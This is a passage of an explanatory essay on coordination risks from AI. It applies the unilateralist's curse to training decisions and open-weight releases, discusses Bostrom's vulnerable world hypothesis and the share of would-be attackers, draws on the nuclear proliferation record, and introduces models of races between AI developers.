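An AI company deciding whether to train a much more powerful system is in a similar position. It has to weigh benefits nobody has seen against a risk nobody can measure well, and it usually can't see what its rivals have concluded. If training the system is a bad idea, with *V\** = −2, and five companies can train it, there is an 11% chance that at least one will go ahead by mistake.

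The number of companies will rise above five because the cost of catching up keeps falling. If 100 groups can afford the project, and their judgment is no better than the original companies' was, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 90%. Restraint by the leading companies therefore delays the project, and the delay helps only if the evidence improves a great deal in the meantime or some rule comes to cover the newcomers.

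A vote among the companies at the frontier would be biased towards action. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have developed the ability to take a dangerous step but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote limited to those who can take the step would exclude them. For example, people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build have a good reason not to found a company that builds it. The vote could include outsiders, but if the dispute depends on confidential results, they won't have the information to judge it.

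Some employees of frontier AI companies have tried to act together. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that 1,324 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a public letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28th, 2026. A letter like this helps employees at different companies learn how many others share their view, which an isolated actor doesn't know. It doesn't bind the existing companies or any new one.

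### Releasing open weights

Until the late 1970s, it seems, only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each chose to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, ending the secrecy despite the four governments' restraint. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite, and argued that this outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb.

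Publishing a model's weights is a unilateral act of the same kind. Suppose that ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 65%. Reducing that to 5% would require each developer's chance of error to be about 0.5%. Developers face the same decision with each new generation of models, and over two generations the chance of at least one dangerous release would be 88%.

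A release also enlarges the pool of capable actors. Building a dangerous system is one risky decision by one developer, but publishing the weights lets everyone who downloads them make further risky decisions, such as whether to remove the safeguards or what to connect the model to. There may be thousands of these people, and the last row of the table then applies even if they all mean well.

The history of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2019, shows how easily one group's judgment can prevail. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version over concerns about misuse. Connor Leahy, a student, trained a copy and decided not to publish it. In *Addendum*, he explains that even an imperfect copy might save someone a good deal of computing in building a more powerful model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University also built a copy, and in *OpenGPT-2* they announced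 that they were publishing the weights so that others could build on them. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the Brown group's estimate of the danger may well have been the best of the three. But their decision would have overridden the others' caution even if they had been wrong.

The developers of far more capable models still disagree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a campaign in defence of open weights. More than 200 companies and organisations signed a letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness is one of the most important routes to safety, because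 many independent teams can find and fix a model's weaknesses.

Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open weights but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

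In the model's terms, the signatories and Amodei have different estimates of *V\**, and the facts don't yet show whose is closer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how hard *V\** is to estimate. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. In his illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders take almost a year and a half. After one year, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of already having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so releasing the model then would add slightly more to the defenders' capabilities. But it would also give nearly the whole capability to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get it. Which effect matters more depends on quantities that nobody has measured properly, and each of the four release policies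 that Commey compares comes out best under some plausible assumptions, so honest reviewers could easily reach opposite answers.

Developers often simplify the problem by asking how much a release would add to what is already public. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's closed frontier models, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had comparable scores. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved the release in part because the model was behind the closed frontier.

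This reasoning may be sound each time a developer uses it, since one more release does little harm if others have already published something equally capable. But it lets the most optimistic developer set the baseline for the others, who then have less reason to hold back. OpenAI delayed that same release over safety concerns, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says of that decision that separate assessments by well-intentioned developers cannot protect the whole system when several of them are approaching the same capabilities.

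### Do the model's assumptions hold for AI?

The model assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research, use many of the same tests and hire one another's staff, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors were identical, all the actors would go ahead or none would, and the risk for an initiative with *V\** = −1 would stay at 16% whatever the number of actors. If the errors overlap only partly, the risk still rises with the number of actors, but more slowly. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 41% for five actors and 84% for 100, compared with 58% and nearly 100% when the errors are independent.

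But shared errors also weaken the remedies. Five developers who rely on the same flawed test won't discover the flaw by comparing results or voting. They need a different test, or someone with different training.

As *N* grows, the errors probably also become more independent, because thousands of groups with different training, languages and politics are less likely to think alike than a dozen companies in two countries.

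Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is sharper when the initiative is irreversible, though they do not assume that it is. If an actor can undo a mistake, the group loses only what it takes to undo it and whatever harm came first. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can withdraw published weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people can improve a model after its release, so it may become considerably more capable than it was when the developer tested it. A developer that judges a model only by its abilities on the day of release will therefore tend to underestimate the danger.

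Irreversibility also means that a single decision to release, at any time, makes the weights public for good. A developer that decides against release in March can reconsider in April, so the weights stay private only if every developer keeps deciding against release.

The last assumption, that everyone is acting for the common good, is too favorable to AI companies. Amazon, Nvidia and the other large signatories of the July letter sell chips, cloud computing or software that people use with open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey models a private laboratory as weighing its profit against only the part of the harm it causes that it would bear itself.

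A private gain has the same effect as a lower threshold for acting. Suppose five developers would each gain 0.5 from going ahead, on the same scale as *V\**, and so act on any estimate above −0.5. For an initiative with *V\** = −1, each one's chance of going ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one does from 58% to 84%. This can happen without any of them knowing that the initiative is harmful. A developer that knew and went ahead for the money would be reckless rather than mistaken.

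### Objections

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority, and it is not clear that the world would have been better off if they had conformed. In their 2013 working paper, they call it embarrassing that, under their principle, Galileo seemingly should have heeded the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Sandberg, one of the three, wrote on a mailing list in 2012 that he intuitively disliked the conclusion, even though he enjoyed having reached it (Sandberg, *Unilateralist*).

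They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failures. Earlier societies may also have been so deferential that the curse did some good by encouraging more people to act alone. If that bias towards deference has since weakened, the curse now does more harm, and they suspect this has happened in science, where originality wins prizes. If the bias is still strong, they accept that removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

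Their remaining reply is that humanity may have been lucky. Luck seems a poor explanation for centuries of progress, because one foolish bet can win but a long series of them usually loses. They answer that the many acts of defiance may have amounted to one big bet on science and innovation, which happened to succeed. This is possible but hard to test, and the same reasoning could explain away almost any record of success. The argument about changing biases is more convincing because one can at least ask whether a particular field today is too deferential, and it would be difficult to argue that AI development is.

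*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It cites people such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to one's group and the difficulty of improving on existing practice already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general principle of conformity would only discourage them more. It says people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms. The essay accepts that caution about sharing weapons technology is sensible, but regards altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of the problem.

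The examples don't fit the model very well. Schindler and Tubman were resisting people who did not share their idea of the common good, and a principle of conformity would not require anyone to defer to slave owners or the Nazi state. Petrov is famous for not taking a step that could have started a nuclear war. The claim about weapons technology is also doubtful, since Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive* each acted alone out of altruism.

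Still, the demand for specific harms is reasonable, and it limits what the curse can justify. The formula describes what happens if *V\** is negative but doesn't establish that it is, so nobody should use it to oppose publishing a small translation model. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, the specific harm is already the reason for concern, and the curse explains why ten separate reviews give less protection than they appear to. A commenter on the essay suggests thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which would keep the benefit of independent judgment. Bostrom and colleagues have much the same aim.

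The working paper also warns that a norm of conformity could strengthen groups that are already too powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving. Society is better off if each boss does what he thinks best. Similarly, if a few leading AI companies agreed never to release a model without one another's consent, they might prevent a disaster, but they would also have a respectable excuse for keeping out competitors. The signatories of the open-weights letter, some of which are large companies, complain that closed models already leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

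Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the group whose views count. They apply this to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, but the American public might have voted for it. For AI, this favors decisions by governments or public bodies over private agreements among developers. But a government can abuse the power to decide who may build AI at least as badly as a company can.

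Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but asks how often it matters in practice, since societies already have institutions that correct for individual misjudgments. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to catch the problem. Entrepreneurs should pursue ideas most people think are worthless, because the market eliminates the bad ones and the good ones benefit everybody. A city trying to alter the global climate would face other governments' objections long before it succeeded.

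Armstrong thinks the curse is a serious concern when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. He says future AI meets all three conditions. In 2016 he deliberately excluded the AI of the time, but that exclusion is now hard to defend for the most capable models, given the lack of a US federal reporting law. His argument also suggests that the curse matters less where a later stage can catch a mistake, as it can with a hosted model that the company monitors but not with published weights.

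The most technical objection is that the curse affects only irrational actors. Suppose five people each receive a signal about whether a step is good, the signal is right 75% of the time, and good and bad steps are equally common. If everyone acts on a favourable signal, your choice matters only when nobody else has acted, which means the other four all had unfavourable signals. In that case the chance that the step is good is under 4%, even though your own signal is favourable, so a rational person would hold back.

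But if everyone reasons this way and nobody ever acts, the others' inaction reveals nothing about their signals, and you should trust your own after all. The consistent solution is for each person with a favourable signal to act only some of the time, 43% of the time in a group of five and 15% in a group of fifteen. Bostrom and colleagues describe a strategy of this kind in a note to the working paper. They agree that sufficiently rational actors could manage the curse without communicating, but doubt that real people are capable of it.

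Bidding experiments support their doubt. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from Holt and Sherman, who in 1994 studied buyers making offers that a seller could accept or refuse. In one version, the average offer was 3.78, but a buyer who thought through what acceptance implied would have offered about 3.00. In another version, where acceptance gave no cause for caution, people offered 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00, so the overpayment came from failing to make that inference. A company with expert advisers might do better, but each of these buyers dealt with only one seller, and the inference is harder when an actor doesn't know how many others there are or what they have seen.

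Perfect rationality only partly solves the problem. With signals that are right 75% of the time, fifteen people who each act on any favourable signal will carry out a harmful step 99% of the time. Fifteen perfectly rational people who cannot communicate will do so 43% of the time, and adding more people barely changes that figure. The fifteen will also miss 18% of the good steps. A majority vote among the same fifteen people will approve a harmful step less than 2% of the time.

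## Easy destruction and the small share who would cause it

Votes, shared evidence and higher thresholds for acting influence only people who want to avoid a catastrophe. People who want to cause one are rare, and until now most of them have lacked the means to do much damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a new technology gave them the means.

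### Easy nukes

Bostrom recounts that in September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

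Szilard would have tried to keep the idea secret, as he did in reality. But he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Suppose he and Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban all nuclear physics outside government laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what the danger was. Some would realize what it was, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Before long any inventive student could work it out too.

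The government could then try to confiscate the materials, but people would hide some of the glass and batteries, and no modern society can do without metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the rest, and the police raid homes and execute anyone who has the forbidden items. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. If civilization recovered, it would rediscover the method.

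Nobody in 1933 could have known which of these worlds they lived in. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful technology policy.

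### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which he defines by three features.

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
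2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

All three describe the present world fairly well. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and the great powers have not managed to get rid of their nuclear weapons. The doubtful premise is that a black ball exists and that people will draw it.

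Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is far worse than the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures. He presumes that people who distrust surveillance would still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

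The hypothesis covers several kinds of vulnerability. Some technologies could give ordinary governments an incentive to strike first, and others could cause a disaster by accident. The kind that depends on the apocalyptic residual comes from easy-destruction technologies, which let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.

### How easy is too easy?

A technology that does more damage per incident can threaten civilization even if it is harder to use. Bostrom illustrates this with two versions of the thought experiment. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilization is clearly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons. A well-funded terrorist organisation would be much more dangerous than it is today, but most cities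 would probably survive, so this might not count as a vulnerability.

"Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five people a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions after one release. Only one group has to succeed, and only once, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The table shows how many attacks it would take to kill 1.2 billion people, and what share of humanity the attackers would be if each acted alone and only once. It assumes that everyone has the technology, that every attack succeeds, and that no two attacks hit the same people.

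| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Attackers as a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 70 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 700 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment can deter. That would be over 8,000 people, more than enough for every row of the table. If the share is 100 times smaller, about 80 people would still be enough for the last two rows.

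One person could not devastate civilization with ordinary city-destroying bombs, even if each were easy to build, because they would have to get bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught. But hundreds of people, without knowing about one another, might each destroy one city for their own reasons, such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen.

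### What would stabilize such a world

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and he thinks two of them offer little. The first of the two is to restrict technology. Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible, and he thinks the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time, but it doesn't solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

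The other weak remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy-destruction technologies by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology of this kind would require, and the number could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the required number falls between half the original residual and all of it. That band covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance of landing in it is about 10% if the plausible range spans three orders of magnitude, and about 5% if it spans six.

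Reducing the share of people who would misuse a technology helps more while the technology is still hard to use. If only specialists in one kind of laboratory could misuse it, screening them would make a real difference for a few years. American laboratories already have to assess staff who get access to dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet those staff too. Bostrom points out that other countries may be laxer, and that the rules focus on microbe samples although information is increasingly the problem.

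That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which he thinks would have to become far stronger than they have ever been. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. At about $140 per person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance is also necessary, because one state that refused to police its citizens could expose everyone else to a pandemic.

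Bostrom does not say that the world should build this. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that the possibility is a reason to favour stronger policing and governance, roughly in proportion to how probable the hypothesis is.

### How many people would do it?

Nobody has measured the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom supports his figure of one in a million by arguing that people are so diverse that some fraction would choose any given action, however cruel or self-defeating. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) make a similar argument in *Existential Terrorism*, but they expect only that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people, or about one in a billion, want humanity wiped out. That is a lower limit, and it concerns extinction, while Bostrom's figure concerns people who would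 destroy a city. Still, the two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, and no existing data set could narrow the gap.

Researchers have mostly studied who such people are and what they want. The philosopher Emile Torres calls the danger they pose "agential risk". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) illustrates the idea with two imaginary worlds. In world A, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can reach it. B is much safer if judged only by its technology, but A is the better place to live if nobody there would ever use the weapons and a few people in B are eager to. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two papers that Torres published in 2018 try to catalogue every kind of agent who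 might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. The differences matter for prevention. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small enlightened band, and so would have had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable. Such a typology can help the police recognise a dangerous group, but it doesn't measure how common these groups are.

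Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to want the end of humanity or civilization. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. A strict version of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that ending all life would be merciful, though no known group has adopted that goal. People with such beliefs usually do nothing violent, and many who expect an apocalypse are content to wait for it.

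The clearest case of a group with both the intent and some of the means is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement whose leader came to believe that he had to bring about the coming apocalypse. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for making earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks that both groups would probably have used them. Neither came close to destroying a civilization. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman found that the ambition of such groups had always far exceeded their ability. They judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, but added that AI might lower the barriers considerably.

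Groups like Aum Shinrikyo have been rare, but that doesn't settle how large *m* is, because an attack requires both a motive and the means. The historical record would look the same whether few people wanted to carry out attacks or most of those who wanted to could not. Wider access to the means would change little in the first case but might change a great deal in the second.

These figures concern people who want mass death, but *m* also includes reckless actors, who are surely more common. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. He thinks the project's leaders, who were not part of the apocalyptic residual, might have gone ahead with the test anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

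### Why only nine states have the bomb

States are easier to count than would-be terrorists, and the nuclear record is the best evidence of how actors behave when they could acquire a catastrophic weapon. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able. Three years later Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built them, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. After India's test in 1974 the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear states, but since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989.

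Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on nuclear risk, writes in Asterisk that two dozen countries keep some ability to build nuclear weapons as a hedge, while nine have built them. He explains the difference by saying that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building them.

Much of the evidence supports him. Pakistan and North Korea showed that a poor country could build the bomb if it was determined enough, so the technical obstacles cannot explain why richer countries don't have it. The NPT was weak in its early years, when it lacked effective verification and France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had all declined to join. Robichaud says a patient cheater would probably succeed even now, because the treaty allows members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and come very close to having a weapon.

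But the regime changed the choices governments faced. The United States protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and governments that decided they did not need the bomb had often done so under an American guarantee. The Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporters agreed in 1974 on a list of items that required inspection. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures, though it is hard to tell how much of the norm would have survived without the guarantees and the threats.

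States therefore showed restraint mainly by choice, but the regime's incentives shaped much of that choice. Those incentives worked because governments have territory, trade and alliances to lose. Nobody could have persuaded Aum Shinrikyo to give up its weapons in exchange for a security guarantee, and sanctions would not have frightened its leader. The restraint of states is therefore poor evidence about the apocalyptic residual, which consists of actors who cannot be swayed by incentives or deterred.

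The record on use is similarly limited as evidence. The armed states have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 country-years since Nagasaki without using one in war, but there would be about a 5% chance of such a record even if each country had a 0.6% chance of using a weapon in any given year. With nine armed states, that rate would give an even chance of nuclear use within 13 years. Some of this record may also be luck. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, although other scholars think the risk was always very low.

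Individuals in these states have also had the means. Bostrom notes that the number of American officers physically able to launch a nuclear weapon during the Cold War was probably quite large, and none of them did so without orders. This record is encouraging evidence about carefully selected people who work under supervision, usually with colleagues watching, but it is much weaker evidence about strangers who download a file.

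The record would also be less comforting if acquiring the technology were itself dangerous. Of the 33 or so countries that could have nuclear weapons, a little over a quarter have built them. The world has survived this because a bomb does no harm until someone decides to use it. If training a sufficiently powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe whatever its developer intended, restraint by three quarters of the capable actors would not be enough.

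### Why the share may change

The share of malicious people can be higher among those who hold a dangerous capability than in the general population, because malicious people have more motive to acquire it. Suppose one person in a million is malicious, and a capability takes some trouble to acquire. If one ordinary person in a thousand bothers to get it, but one malicious person in ten does, then about one holder in 10,000 is malicious, a hundred times the share in the general population.

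If the capability became so convenient that half of all ordinary people had it, along with every malicious one, the malicious share of holders would drop to two in a million, but the number of malicious holders would rise from 800 to 8,000. The danger can therefore grow while *m* falls, so a regime is not necessarily adequate just because nearly all users are harmless.

Easy access also attracts opportunists who would never have made a special effort to get the capability. Bostrom observes that malicious hackers already act out of greed, political conviction and curiosity, and that some have disabled a city's services to extort money. He adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer. So *m* differs between capabilities. It is probably much higher for a model that can shut down a hospital's computers than for one that can help start a pandemic, because a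 person can profit from the first and expect to enjoy the money.

The share can also jump after the first attack. Bostrom thinks an act of mass destruction becomes more tempting once someone has carried it out, because everyone then knows it is possible. If he is right, years without an attack could lead analysts to underestimate how many people would attempt one later.

AI's most likely effect seems to be making accomplices unnecessary. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the need for a group an important safeguard because its members must share the same extreme motive, and far fewer ideologies can hold such a group together than can inspire a lone individual. If one person in a million would join a plot to destroy civilization, someone with 500 acquaintances would have only about a one-in-2,000 chance of knowing such a person. Cults and online forums raise those odds by bringing like-minded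 people together, but they also make these people easier for the police to find.

Accomplices can also change their minds or talk carelessly. If each one had a 10% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with five accomplices would stay secret 59% of the time, and one with twenty only 12% of the time. An AI system that did the work of expert accomplices would remove most of this protection. The effect would be smaller for a hosted model than for open weights on a private machine, because the hosting company can monitor and report requests.

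In a January 2026 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says AI would raise a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people but lacks the discipline or skill to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that most individual bad actors are disturbed, and that the unskilled ones might have benefited most from AI making it easier to kill many people. He would bet against biological attacks happening the moment they become widely possible, but he worries that a small risk adds up across millions of people and several years.

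Few people have had both a virologist's knowledge and a mass murderer's motive, perhaps partly because the training is long. It takes years of patience and puts students among teachers and colleagues who may notice that something is wrong. If AI supplies the knowledge without the training, the need for expertise no longer filters out potential attackers. It is uncertain how far this has already happened. An attacker would still need equipment and practical skill, and Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about how soon small groups could overcome the remaining obstacles in biology.

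### Is the danger real, and is the cure worse?

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He grants that Bostrom never claims that the world is vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were saying that guns, germs, hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and Hanson had never seen data showing such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person working alone 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's co-author on the unilateralist's curse, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. Sandberg said that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equal on one index of lethality per dollar, and that heavy weapons need large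 support teams.

A reader replied under the post that thieves don't pay for any of that. He claimed that large numbers of nuclear weapons stood unguarded after the Soviet Union collapsed. His point applies even better to AI, because someone who downloads open weights needs neither the money nor the expert staff used to build the model.

The absence of a trend up to 2018 is also weak evidence against a black ball, which would by definition be a break with the past. This is a fair answer, but it means that no amount of reassuring history could count against the hypothesis, so anyone applying it to AI should have evidence about AI. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which successive models complete more of a simulated attack on a company network, come closest to the series Hanson wanted, but they measure what models can do in a laboratory, not how much harm small groups have caused.

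Past alarms are another reason for doubt. For decades, officials and scholars wrongly predicted that nuclear weapons would spread to dozens of countries. But some of those warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. Robichaud writes that the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate against proliferation when they saw a wave of it approaching, and that India's nuclear test prompted much stronger controls. It would be unfair to count these warnings either as simple false alarms or as proof that the forecasters were right.

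Hanson's legal objection is harder to answer. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears that designing policies around unlikely extremes makes bad policy. For every far-fetched scenario that calls for more governance, someone could describe another that calls for less, such as a tyrant taking over a world government that can never be removed. He faults Bostrom for considering only one side. He also expects governments to handle this scenario badly, partly because the policy world handled extreme nanotechnology scenarios poorly. He would instead improve governance in general, so that societies can get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

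Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure. He replies in part that a system able to intercept plotters takes many years to build, while a black ball might come with only days of warning. If a project begins in calm conditions and requires many independent parties to each consent before anyone can see the data, it might also prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis.

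Kallenborn and Ackerman give a reason to take the opposite fear just as seriously. A major attack could lead well-meaning governments to adopt ubiquitous surveillance, which authoritarians could then exploit. They mention the Reichstag fire, which the Nazis used to gain exclusive control of Germany. On their account, terrorists who could never destroy civilization themselves might still cause lasting harm through the response they provoke.

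A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that criticises the hypothesis, argues that critics often misread Bostrom as saying that the world needs mass surveillance now, when he claims only that it would be necessary given a particular kind of black ball. This is right about Bostrom's conclusion, but it makes his position sound more modest than it is. If the surveillance system has to exist before the black ball appears, the case for building it has to be made before anyone knows that there is one.

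How much of this applies to AI depends on whether narrower measures are enough. Bostrom suggests starting with those. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for everyone else, so that nobody would need to own a machine. These measures target the steps an attacker would have to take after getting advice from a model, and they intrude on far fewer people than requiring everyone to wear a tag around their neck. But they protect only against particular threats, and Bostrom warns that even this protection may be temporary.

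## Races between many teams

Competing developers could cause a catastrophe even if nobody wants one and everybody judges the risk correctly, because each may accept a risk that it would refuse if it had no rivals. The relevant number is *n*, the count of teams close enough to the front to compete for first place. Economists and political scientists have studied *n* with mathematical models, and their results differ on whether adding a team makes a race more dangerous.

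### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race that several later papers extend or dispute. In this race, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

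The maximum *μ* determines how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If *μ* is 5, differences in capability usually decide the race, so taking fewer precautions helps little. If *μ* is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the least careful one wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams (unrelated to the estimation errors in the unilateralist's curse). A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

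Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Real teams could reach it gradually, as one cuts its precautions slightly, the others respond, and so on until no team gains from further cuts.

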